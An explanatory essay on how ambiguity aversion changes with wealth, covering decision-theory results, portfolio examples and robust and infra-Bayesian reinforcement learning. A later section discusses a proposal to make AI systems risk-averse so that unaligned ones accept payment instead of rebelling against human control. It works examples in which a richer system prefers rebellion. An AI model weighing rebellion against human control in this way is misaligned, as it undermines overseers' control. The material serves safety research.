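
The agent with logarithmic utility from the first section fails this test, since it declined a coin toss when it had $1,000 and accepted the same toss when it had $10,000. The poorer and richer selves disagree about whether the toss is better than their current wealth, so neither can count as more ambiguity averse than the other. The definition therefore cannot classify this agent, even if the agent maximizes expected utility and ignores ambiguity altogether.

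Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent that satisfies the routine axioms can have ambiguity aversion that consistently falls, rises or stays constant as wealth grows only if it has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). This means its utility must be linear or exponential in money. CARA is not sufficient, because some CARA agents become more ambiguity averse over one range of wealth and less so over another.

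The restriction has the same purpose as Ghirardato and Marinacci's rule that the two agents must share a utility function. A person at two levels of wealth is in effect two agents, and only CARA gives them the same attitude to gambles with known probabilities. Consider an agent with maxmin preferences and logarithmic utility that can win $300 or lose $100, and whose lowest probability of winning is 0.3. If it has $500, taking the bet is worth the same to it as having about $492 for sure, so it refuses. If it has $1,000, taking the bet is worth the same as having about $1,005 for sure, so it accepts. It would make the same choices if it knew that the probability of winning was exactly 0.3, so its greater willingness to bet comes entirely from its attitude to risk.

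Cherbonnier and Gollier proposed a definition in 2015, discussed by Xue, that does not separate risk aversion from ambiguity aversion. It requires only that an agent that rejects an uncertain act at one level of wealth also rejects it at every lower level. The logarithmic maxmin agent can satisfy this condition. In the smooth model, the condition holds when both u and the combined function φ(u) have decreasing absolute risk aversion. The definition describes how boldness appears to an observer, but does not identify which of the two attitudes causes it.

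Separating the causes excludes many realistic agents. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, about 60% of the subjects in the only experiment they knew of on the question had CARA, which leaves a large minority unclassified. They also considered two looser comparisons. The first compares lotteries only with acts that have no known-odds component, but for maxmin preferences and several related kinds it still leads to CARA. The second uses only bets with two outcomes. It allows any attitude to risk, but it can treat two maxmin agents as equally averse to ambiguity when one of them considers a strictly larger set of distributions.

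An agent with logarithmic utility can be classified if wealth multiplies payoffs instead of adding to them. Doubling every payoff adds ln 2 to the agent's utility in every state. If the agent has variational preferences, adding the same amount of utility in every state doesn't change its choices, so its ambiguity aversion is constant in relative terms. This version of the definition is also restricted, to agents whose attitude to known gambles stays the same when all payoffs change in proportion.

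The utility definition avoids these restrictions because it holds the agent's utility function fixed and changes only the baseline. Xue's agents can become less averse to risk and ambiguity at the same time. But one must know the agent's utility function to determine what counts as an equal improvement in every state.

### Translating between wealth and utility

A property of exponential utility from the first section connects the two definitions for CARA agents. With u(c) = −e^(−αc), adding w to every payoff multiplies every utility by e^(−αw) (Baillon and Placido, 2019, *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*). If the agent is risk averse, α is positive and extra money makes the multiplier less than 1, so utilities shrink toward zero. If the agent is risk loving, its utility can be written as e^(ρc) with ρ > 0, and extra money makes utilities grow. Only a risk-neutral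 agent gains the same amount of utility in every state.

How ambiguity aversion changes with wealth therefore depends, for risk-neutral agents, on how I responds to a change in the baseline and, for all others, on how I responds to a change in scale. The table restates the classification by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, where λ is any number between 0 and 1, k is any positive number, and utility is written in the exponential forms above.

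| Ambiguity aversion in wealth | Risk-averse CARA agent | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-loving CARA agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | I(λU) ≥ λI(U) | I(U + k) ≥ I(U) + k | I(λU) ≤ λI(U) |
| Constant | I(λU) = λI(U) | I(U + k) = I(U) + k | I(λU) = λI(U) |
| Rises | I(λU) ≤ λI(U) | I(U + k) ≤ I(U) + k | I(λU) ≥ λI(U) |

The middle column is the utility definition, so the two definitions agree for risk-neutral agents, but they can differ in the outer columns. Maxmin preferences satisfy every equation in the row for constant aversion, so a maxmin agent with CARA has constant ambiguity aversion by both definitions, whatever its attitude to risk.

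For a risk-averse CARA agent that likes to hedge, ambiguity aversion that falls with utility also falls with wealth. Let I(U) = m, which is negative because all of the agent's utilities are. Because the agent likes to hedge, the mixture λU + (1 − λ)m is worth at least m. Adding −(1 − λ)m, which is positive, to every outcome turns the mixture into λU. Since aversion falls with utility, the value rises by at least the amount added, to λm or more, which is the condition in the table. The converse fails, so for these agents falling aversion in wealth is the easier condition to meet.

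### Constant in utility, falling in wealth

The ambiguity aversion of variational agents other than maxmin ones is constant in utility, but it can still vary with wealth. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if such an agent is not risk neutral, its ambiguity aversion falls with wealth exactly when it is risk averse with CARA, and rises with wealth exactly when it is risk loving with CARA.

This follows from the effect of stakes in the previous section, where shrinking all utilities by a factor a was equivalent to dividing every penalty c(p) by a. For a risk-averse CARA agent, extra wealth w shrinks utilities by a = e^(−αw), so the penalties grow by a factor of e^(αw). Pessimistic distributions are then penalized more heavily and have less influence on the agent's choices. Maxmin agents, as before, do not respond to the change of scale.

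Suppose u(c) = −e^(−c), and an act pays 1 unit of money under model A and 0 under model B. The agent has multiplier preferences with equal reference weights and θ = 0.2, which is a concern of strength 1/θ = 5. With no other wealth, its utilities are −e^(−1), or about −0.368, and −1. The multiplier formula gives

−0.2 × ln(0.5 × e^(0.368/0.2) + 0.5 × e^(1/0.2)) ≈ −0.870,

and the sure payment with this utility is −ln(0.870), or about 0.14. The next table repeats the calculation at higher levels of wealth and adds two other agents with the same utility function. One is neutral to ambiguity and averages the models equally, and the other has maxmin preferences with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 on model A. Each of the last three columns gives the sure sum that the agent values as much as the act, on top of its wealth.

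| Wealth | Utility under A / B | Multiplier | Maxmin | Ambiguity neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.368 / −1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −0.135 / −0.368 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.050 / −0.135 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.007 / −0.018 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The last column is constant because, under CARA, risk aversion puts the act's value 0.12 below its average payoff of 0.5 at every level of wealth. For the multiplier agent, ambiguity aversion lowers the value by a further 0.24 at wealth 0 but only about 0.05 at wealth 2. If this agent is offered a sure 0.25 instead of the act, it takes the sure payment at wealth 0 and the act at wealth 1, so it becomes bolder in the sense that it accepts an act it refused before. The maxmin agent never becomes bolder in this sense.

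The multiplier agent's θ is 0.2 throughout, but the utility gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 0.632 at wealth 0 to 0.086 at wealth 2, because an additional unit of money is worth less to a richer agent. The agent with 2 units therefore ranks acts as the agent with no wealth would if its concern had strength 0.68 instead of 5. The distribution that determines its valuation of the act gives model A a weight of 0.39, up from 0.04 at wealth 0.

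Adding two units of money raises utility by 0.865 under model B, where the act pays nothing, but by only 0.318 under model A, so it is not an equal improvement in utility either. Raising utility by 0.3 under both models would take about 0.36 units of money under B and 1.69 under A. The multiplier agent's value would then rise by exactly 0.3, as constant aversion in utility requires.

Since the boldness comes from smaller stakes, larger stakes can undo it. Only losses can make the stakes large enough, because at wealth 2 the agent's utility is −0.135 and no prize can raise it above zero. An act that costs the richer agent 1 unit under model A and 2 under model B leaves it with 1 or 0. The penniless agent faced the same final outcomes, and the richer agent values them just as cautiously. How much a richer agent chooses to stake is therefore a separate question from whether it accepts a bet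 of fixed size.

With risk-loving utility, the effect reverses. Let u(c) = e^c and 1/θ = 1, with the same act as before. The agent values the act at 0.42 with no other wealth and at 0.09 with 2 units, because extra money now raises the stakes in utility.

However, a risk-averse CARA agent need not become bolder with wealth, even if it is not a maxmin agent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a form of the smooth model in which the agent first calculates a certainty equivalent in money under each model, using −e^(−αc), and then combines these amounts using −e^(−βc), with β larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, the act in the example is worth 0.28 at every level of wealth. The agent's caution about models applies directly to money, so it does not weaken as extra money adds less utility. Measured in utility, this agent's ambiguity aversion rises with the baseline. Adding 0.3 to its utility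 under each model raises its valuation of the act by only about 0.26.

An agent's designer would choose these details when setting its objective. Suppose the shop agent has multiplier preferences over models of its customers. If its utility is profit, a larger bank balance leaves its choices unchanged. If its utility is −e^(−αc) in total wealth, a larger balance makes it accept new pricing plans that it used to refuse, even though θ, its attitude to known gambles and its knowledge of its customers stay the same. If its caution applies to certainty equivalents in money, as in the smooth model with α and β, a larger balance again makes no difference.

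## Whether an agent with more resources stakes more under ambiguity

An agent that accepts an uncertain act must still decide how much to stake on it. Economists model this as a choice of how to divide wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one, and study how the division changes as the agent grows richer. When the uncertain asset is ambiguous, that change depends on the agent's attitude to risk and the shape of the bet as well as on its attitude to ambiguity.

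### A safe asset and an ambiguous one

In the version that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues analyze, an agent with wealth w puts an amount β into an ambiguous asset and the rest into a safe one. A dollar in the ambiguous asset becomes r_s dollars in state s, and a dollar in the safe asset becomes r_f dollars in every state. Final wealth in state s is therefore

w × r_f + β × (r_s − r_f).

The agent cannot borrow or bet against either asset, so β lies between 0 and w.

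If the agent's ambiguity aversion is constant in wealth, extra wealth raises the certainty equivalent of every portfolio by the same amount, so the agent ranks the portfolios it could already afford as before. If it is averse to both risk and ambiguity and held some of each asset, it keeps the same dollar amount in the ambiguous one, which becomes a smaller share of its wealth. If it had put everything into the ambiguous asset, it may now stake more, but only because it can afford more.

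If ambiguity aversion instead stays the same when all payoffs change in proportion, the share of wealth staked is constant and the stake in dollars grows in proportion to wealth. Economists have tested for constant relative risk aversion by checking whether investors keep a steady share of their wealth in risky assets. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that a steady share also fits investors who find the asset ambiguous and whose ambiguity aversion is constant in this sense.

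In this example, one asset doubles the stake under model A and halves it under model B, and a safe asset returns the money. In the table, the CARA agents have the utility function u(c) = −e^(−0.001c), and the multiplier agent has θ = 0.2. The maxmin agents consider every weight on model A from 0.4 to 0.6, while the others give the two models equal weight.

| Agent | Stake with $1,000 | Stake with $2,000 | Stake with $4,000 |
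|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, neutral to ambiguity | $462 | $462 | $462 |
| CARA, maxmin | $192 | $192 | $192 |
| CARA, multiplier | $167 | $283 | $426 |
| Logarithmic utility, maxmin | $200 | $400 | $800 |
| Linear utility, smooth with φ = ln | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The maxmin agent with logarithmic utility stakes a fifth of its wealth, so it stakes four times as much when it has four times the wealth, even though it considers the same distributions throughout. An agent with the same utility function but no ambiguity aversion would stake half its wealth. Ambiguity aversion therefore lowers the stake by 60% at every level of wealth, and the stake grows with wealth because of the agent's attitude to risk.

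### When ambiguity aversion falls with wealth

One might expect an agent whose ambiguity aversion falls with wealth to stake more as it grows richer. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the stake at least never shrinks for two kinds of agent, if they hold some of each asset. The first is risk neutral and follows the smooth ambiguity model, with a concave φ for which −φ″/φ′ never rises. The second has multiplier preferences and risk-averse CARA utility.

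The multiplier agent in the table is of the latter kind. As it grows richer, its stake rises toward the $462 staked by the CARA agent that ignores ambiguity, but falls from 17% of its wealth to 11%.

For other agents the question is open. "It eluded us to which extent a general portfolio result holds," they write. The question is hard because falling aversion constrains only comparisons with a sure option, such as staking nothing. Suppose a poor agent values a small stake at $5 more than no stake, and a large one at $6 more. When the agent grows richer, these values rise to $9 and $8. Both stakes have gained relative to no stake, as falling aversion requires, but the agent now prefers the small one.

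The economist Menahem Yaari found an example of this kind in a slightly different framework. His agent likes to diversify and becomes less averse to uncertainty as it grows richer, but over some range of wealth it invests less in the uncertain asset.

### Accepting more bets without staking more

Cherbonnier and Gollier (2011) compare the two senses of boldness in *Decreasing aversion under ambiguity*, the working paper behind their 2015 definition. An agent with maxmin preferences meets that definition, and so keeps accepting its old bets as it grows richer, if and only if its utility function has decreasing absolute risk aversion.

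If a maxmin agent rejects a bet at some level of wealth, its set of probability distributions includes one, p, under which the bet is no better than keeping that wealth. An agent with the same utility function that knew p to be correct would reject the bet too. If its absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth, it would also reject the bet at every lower level of wealth. The maxmin agent never values the bet above the bet's expected utility under p, so it also rejects the bet at those lower levels.

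The size of the set of distributions plays no part in this proof, so the agent's treatment of ambiguity need not change.

Even if it accepts more bets, a richer maxmin agent need not invest more. In a counterexample by Cherbonnier and Gollier, a maxmin agent has wealth 10 and utility u(c) = c − 1/c, for which absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. It considers two distributions for the return on one unit of an asset:

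- a 47.4% chance of losing 8 and a 52.6% chance of gaining 9;
- a 10.7% chance of losing 9, an 86.2% chance of gaining 2 and a 3.1% chance of gaining 3.

At this level of wealth, the agent's best choice is to hold exactly one unit, where both distributions give the same expected utility. With a little more wealth, expected utility at one unit rises slightly faster under the 8-or-9 distribution, so the other distribution becomes the worst case. Under that distribution, a smaller investment gives higher expected utility, so the agent invests less.

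With these numbers the cut is well under 1% of the investment, and a further rise in wealth soon reverses it. Cherbonnier and Gollier prove that a maxmin agent with a common utility function, either logarithmic or power with decreasing absolute risk aversion, never reduces its investment as it grows richer. To prove the same for the smooth model, they assume that u and φ both have aversion that falls as their arguments rise, and that the candidate distributions can be ranked from worst to best in a strong sense. Gollier relied on a similar ranking to show that greater ambiguity aversion reduces investment, so the size of a stake is an imperfect measure of ambiguity aversion even when wealth is fixed.

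### Keeping caution in proportion to wealth

Economists who use multiplier preferences to describe long-term investors often want caution about the model to persist however rich the investor becomes, which is the opposite of the effect in the table. A fixed θ usually prevents that caution from persisting.

Consider an agent with utility W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where W is wealth and γ, which is not 1, is its relative risk aversion. It invests for a short period in an asset whose average return exceeds the safe return by m and whose returns have variance σ². The agent suspects that the true average is lower. If returns are normally distributed, lowering the average by h standard deviations carries a relative-entropy penalty of θ × h²/2. Setting this penalty against the utility lost gives the worst case for each investment, and the agent's best response is to invest the share

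m / (σ² × (γ + W^(1−γ)/θ)).

In the denominator, γ measures caution about risk and W^(1−γ)/θ measures caution about the model. With γ = 2 the second term is 1/(θW), so an agent with ten times the wealth is a tenth as cautious about its model. If m is 5%, σ is 20% and the second term starts at 3, the agent invests 25% of its wealth. With ten times as much wealth it invests 54%, and with a hundred times as much it invests 62%, close to the 62.5% it would invest if it fully trusted its model. If γ is less than 1, caution about the model grows with wealth instead.

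In 2004 the economist Pascal Maenhout proposed letting θ vary with the agent's circumstances. He replaced the strength of the concern, 1/θ, with

κ / ((1 − γ) × V),

where κ is a fixed number and V is the highest expected utility that the agent can reach from its current wealth. In the short-period example, (1 − γ) × V is W^(1−γ), so wealth cancels and the share becomes

m / (σ² × (γ + κ)).

With κ = 3, the agent invests 25% at every level of wealth. The same cancellation occurs in Maenhout's own model, where the investor trades continuously over many years.

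The rescaling keeps the share of wealth invested constant, so an agent with ten times the wealth still stakes ten times as much. Under this rescaling, the investment depends only on the sum γ + κ, so an observer of this one choice cannot tell whether the investor doubts the model or simply dislikes risk.

### What counts as wealth for an AI agent

In these results, wealth is what the agent owns before it chooses, and any part it does not stake adds to its outcome in every state. An AI agent has several resources that might count as wealth, and they affect its choices in different ways.

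Of an AI agent's resources, money is the closest match to wealth, but the money an agent handles usually belongs to someone else. A larger balance in a shop's account is wealth for the agent running the shop only if the agent's objective depends on the total balance. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, considers AI systems that receive their own payments. It defines a system's wealth as its net worth plus the present value of its expected future payments. These payments could be money or computing time to spend on the system's own goals.

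Computing power is less like a bank balance when the agent uses it for the task at hand, because extra computation then doesn't add the same amount to every outcome. It may improve some acts and not others, or help the agent find out which model is right.

A task budget that the agent must return when it finishes adds nothing to the final outcome, but it limits how much the agent can stake. The ambiguity-neutral CARA agent in the table wants to stake $462, so it stakes all of a $200 budget but only $462 of a $1,000 budget. The agent looks bolder with the larger budget, although its attitudes are the same.

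Many AI agents learn to maximize accumulated reward, a running score. Past reward has no effect on later choices if the objective is just the sum of rewards. It does affect them if additional reward counts for less as the total grows, or if a low total ends the task.

It is also unclear which resources belong to an AI agent. Developers can run many copies of one AI system at once, and an outside observer may not know whether a copy counts only its own resources as wealth or those of all the copies together.

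### Training AI systems to ignore their wealth

Forethought proposes training AI systems to have CARA attitudes toward resources, partly because a CARA agent's choices between gambles with known odds don't depend on what it regards as its wealth or what unrelated income it expects. Trainers can therefore check whether a system chose correctly without knowing either.

The purpose is to make deals possible with a system whose goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such a system has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars, and is considering a rebellion against human control. It believes the rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it almost unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It also believes that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance people will pay it the x dollars they promised and a 49% chance they will pay nothing.

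Utility cannot exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought puts the necessary offer at about $394. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, that sum is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would cooperate only if offered about 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring.

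CARA utility has an upper bound, so the payment needed to secure cooperation stays low however large the prize for rebellion. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a large enough prize would always outweigh the offer. CARA also prevents a system from becoming more willing to gamble as its payments accumulate. Forethought regards this as a poor description of people but a good target for AI.

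The proposal has several weaknesses, many of which Forethought discusses. No payment is enough if the system thinks that rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. The plan therefore depends on making deals with earlier systems that are less sure of success, and using their work to make later ones safe. Training a system on real opportunities to seize power would also be unsafe, so training would use small gambles, and the system's risk aversion would have to carry over to enormous ones. Forethought cites early experiments in which risk aversion that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes.

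CARA utility also has no lower bound, so such a system gives great weight to very bad outcomes and might disobey a beneficial instruction that slightly raised the chance of a disaster. Forethought accepts that this makes CARA a poor fit for a system whose only goal is to maximize welfare, and prefers to combine CARA with training to follow instructions within limits.

The degree of risk aversion matters too. A system with a coefficient of 0.01 would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would steal the $10.

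A reflective system might also find it absurd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, and abandon its CARA preferences. Forethought replies that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can lead the system through a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. The preferences are therefore consistent, but a system might still have other reasons to change them.

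### CARA does not fix caution about models

The claim that wealth will not make the system bolder assumes that the system maximizes expected utility. A system that did so perfectly would average over its world models, so it would have no ambiguity aversion for wealth to weaken. Training may not produce such a system. Forethought itself worries that a system trained on gambles with stated odds might be cautious at a roulette table but not when it considers rebellion, where the odds are unclear.

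Suppose training gives an agent CARA utility and some dislike of unknown odds. By the result in the previous section, if the agent is risk-averse and has variational preferences other than maxmin, it becomes less averse to ambiguity as it grows richer. CARA utility alone therefore does not keep caution about model uncertainty constant. This conclusion is an inference from combining the two works and appears in neither.

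An example shows how much this could matter. The system has the same utility function and multiplier preferences with θ = 0.2. It has two equally likely models of its situation, one in which rebellion succeeds with probability 90% and one in which it succeeds with probability 10%. Success again brings almost unlimited resources. If the system cooperates, there is a known 45% probability that people will pay it. The table shows how the system's choice changes with the wealth it would keep whatever happened.

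| Wealth | Known chance of success that the system would value equally | Payment needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 23.5% | $74 |
| $100 | 36.4% | $166 |
| $300 | 48.0% | No payment is enough |

In all three rows, the average chance of success is 50% and the system has the same attitude to known gambles. With no wealth, the system is so cautious about the models that it treats rebellion as much less promising than that, and a small payment is enough to outweigh it. With $300, most of this caution has gone, and the system prefers rebellion to a 45% chance of even the largest payment.

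The effect depends on the system keeping its wealth if rebellion fails. If it also lost its savings, a larger balance would give it more to lose and could make cooperation more attractive. The effect also depends on the form of the caution. As before, maxmin preferences or caution applied directly to money would produce no such change.

A trainer could also use Maenhout's idea and multiply θ, the system's trust in its models, by e^(−0.01w), so that θ shrinks as fast as the system's utilities do. But the trainer would then need to know the system's wealth, w, and CARA was supposed to make that unnecessary.

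Forethought suggests another method that might prevent the problem. During ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, trainers would pay the system so that its CARA utility rises linearly with reward. A richer system would receive a larger payment for the same reward. With a coefficient of 0.01, raising utility by 0.1 takes about $11 when the system has nothing and about $22 when it has $69. Higher expected reward then always means higher expected utility under the environment's true probabilities, even if nobody has stated them. This would favor expected-utility choices in ambiguous settings too, to the extent that the training environments resemble the situations the system later faces.

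### When running out of resources ends the task

Scarcity can change an agent's choices even if the agent is risk-neutral and knows all the odds. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose accumulated reward is also their budget. If losses reduce the budget to zero, the task ends and the agent earns nothing more.

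This rule encourages gambling because an agent can never lose more than its remaining budget, but it also encourages caution because running out forfeits all future rewards. The agent's objective remains the expected sum of rewards.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. It can respond in three ways:

| Response | Possible rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 |
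| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 |

When plenty of patience remains, the assistant gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average. If only one round remains and the budget is 10, the assistant can lose at most 10. The moderate answer then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the very detailed one 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the assistant chooses the very detailed answer, the gamble with the worst possible outcome. If many rounds remain, however, survival matters more, and an assistant with a small budget turns to safer responses. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report that it stops choosing the risky answer at some point between 100 and 200 rounds.

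The pattern is provably general. For any number of remaining rounds, an agent with a budget above some threshold simply maximizes average reward. Below that threshold, an agent with a long future tends to protect its survival, while one near the end tends to gamble. More resources can therefore make an agent bolder or more cautious, depending on how much of the task is left.

The assistant's gambling is a problem for its owner, who may have to bear the full loss of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that to discourage it, the designer must raise the reward for safer outcomes, which works only if some available action avoids the bad outcome altogether. A heavier penalty for the bad outcome would not help, because the assistant's loss is already capped at its budget.

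Their model assumes known probabilities, but the cap on losses works the same way under ambiguity. Suppose the assistant has maxmin preferences and knows only that the very detailed answer has between a 1% and a 9% chance of causing a loss of 100. In the last round, with a budget of 10, the lowest expected value of this answer is 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 10 = 8.2, so the assistant prefers it to the moderate answer, at 8. With a budget of 200, the lowest expected value is 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 0.1, so the assistant chooses the moderate answer, at 7. The richer assistant refuses an ambiguous act that the poorer one accepts, although both have the same ambiguity aversion and the same information.

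## How growing knowledge changes a cautious agent's choices

An agent that becomes more competent usually also knows more. Premise 3 of the argument for boldness excludes the effect of this knowledge by holding ambiguity constant. If the knowledge instead reduces ambiguity, a cautious agent can become bolder without any change in its attitude to ambiguity.

### Less ambiguity or less aversion

The new plan in the earlier example pays 10 units of utility under model A and 0 under model B. The maxmin agent considered every weight on model A from 0.3 to 0.7, so it valued the plan at 3 and chose a safe 4 instead. Suppose this agent runs a shop that keeps opening in new markets, and model A fits the customers in some markets and model B in the rest. After watching many markets and finding that model A fits about half of them, the agent considers only weights from 0.45 to 0.55. It still judges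 every plan by the worst weight in its set, but it now values the new plan at 4.5 and chooses it over the safe 4.

If the new range lies inside the old one, no plan loses value, because a plan's worst case over the narrower range can't be worse than its worst case over the wider one. But data can also move the range, so learning can reduce ambiguity and still show that the odds are bad. For example, if model A fitted only a quarter of the markets and the range became 0.2 to 0.3, the new plan would be worth 2.

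*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) separates the ambiguity an agent perceives from its attitude to that ambiguity. A probability distribution over the candidate models represents the perceived ambiguity, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The agent's attitude determines how this distribution is turned into a set of models, and the agent judges each act by the worst model in the set. For an agent that cares about expected payoffs, one simple version amounts to averaging over the least favorable share of its beliefs, with a smaller share representing greater aversion.

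The table applies this version to the new plan. The agent considers all weights in the stated range equally likely.

| Case | Possible weights on model A | Beliefs averaged | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 to 0.75 | Worst 20% | 3 |
| More data | 0.4375 to 0.5625 | Worst 20% | 4.5 |
| Weaker aversion | 0.25 to 0.75 | Worst 80% | 4.5 |

An observer who sees only this choice can't tell the last two cases apart, but could do so in an unfamiliar setting. If the shop expanded to a country where knowledge of its past markets didn't apply, the agent that had only learned would again value a similar plan at 3 and refuse it, while the agent with the weaker aversion would still accept.

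Van Oosten and Wang also prove that if the true model is among the candidates and the agent's beliefs settle on it, every model in the worst-case set approaches the true model, however averse to ambiguity the agent is. With enough data, the agent therefore acts as if it knew the odds, and only its attitude to risk still affects its choices.

### Robust reinforcement learning

Engineers have built this kind of caution into reinforcement learning since at least 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for it. In the standard setting, the agent is always in some state, and each action moves it to a new state with certain probabilities. A transition model lists those probabilities. A robust agent has a set P(s, a) of possible transition models for each state s and action a, and it plans for the worst of them:

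V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of (r(s, a) + γ × E_p[V(s′)]),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount factor and s′ is the next state. This is the maxmin rule, applied at every step.

The set can come from data, for example as the usual 95% confidence interval for an action's chance of success. Suppose success is worth 10 and the action has succeeded in half of its trials. After 24 trials the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so a cautious agent, using the low end, values the action at about 3. That value rises to about 4 after 96 trials and 4.5 after 384. An agent with a safe alternative worth 4 would switch to the action after about 96 trials.

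But an agent that refuses the action never gets those trials. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out a related problem with the robust methods of 2005. These methods assume that the agent roughly knows all the transition probabilities, but it could learn them only by exploring, which includes observing every failure the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

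### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent gets its early experience from a mentor, who may be a human or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent starts with a prior over a set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across the selected models is highest. With β = 0.95 and four models with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, it plans for the worst of the first three. If later data raise the first model's probability to 0.97, it plans for that model alone.

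The agent also decides when to hand over to the mentor. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls toward zero. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to favor the better action. The agent's pessimism, set by β, stays the same throughout, so it defers less because it has learned more.

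Yet one part of its caution survives the learning. Let E be some event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world model. The number c compares the true model with a doomsday model, which makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the doomsday model's prior weight divided by the true model's. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the bound is 80% for β = 0.99 and 98% for β = 0.999.

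Until E happens, both models predict everything equally well, so data cannot shift weight from one to the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the doomsday model in its set and avoids E, even if nobody has told it that E is bad. Experience makes the agent bolder only where its models made different predictions and one of them turned out to be right.

These guarantees require that the true environment and the mentor's policy both be among the agent's models, and that the event be simple enough for the models to detect. They don't prevent the mentor from causing the event. The results on performance and deference hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. Cohen and Hutter make the first requirement easy to satisfy by allowing an enormous class of computable models, but this makes the calculation intractable. They offer the agent as an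 ideal for practical systems to approximate.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

An AI agent is part of the world that it models, along with people and other systems at least as complex as itself, so any set of models that it can handle probably leaves out the exact truth. The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this. Like a maxmin agent, an infra-Bayesian agent judges a plan by the worst case over a set. The members of the set are more general than probability distributions, however. Each one, which we can call an evaluator, values a plan f at

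λ × E_μ[f] + b,

where μ is a probability distribution over histories (sequences of actions and observations), λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. Neither λ nor b can be negative in the simple version described here. Maxmin preferences have λ = 1 and b = 0 throughout. Variational preferences have λ = 1, with the cost of each distribution as the offset.

Observations change each evaluator's scale and offset. Suppose a plan would have been worth 0.6 if demand had been low, and the agent then sees that demand is high. An evaluator that gave high demand a probability of 0.5 now has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The offset is the plan's value in the branch that did not happen, weighted by that branch's probability. Including it keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. The agent then rescales all its evaluators together, so that a sure 0 is worth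 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working implementation. The program handles small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the extreme points of the set of evaluators, because no other evaluator can affect the worst case. With a single evaluator, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems.

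The experiments mostly use bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms that give rewards with unknown probabilities. In one, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even after a long run of successes on the first arm, since the process could still lower that arm's probability to 0.3 at the next step. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, though with a uniform prior it would also choose the second arm.

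In another experiment, the agent can learn which of two arms is better. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. The world may also be risky, in which case the better arm sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether the world is risky. In the table, regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy given full knowledge of the world.

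| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

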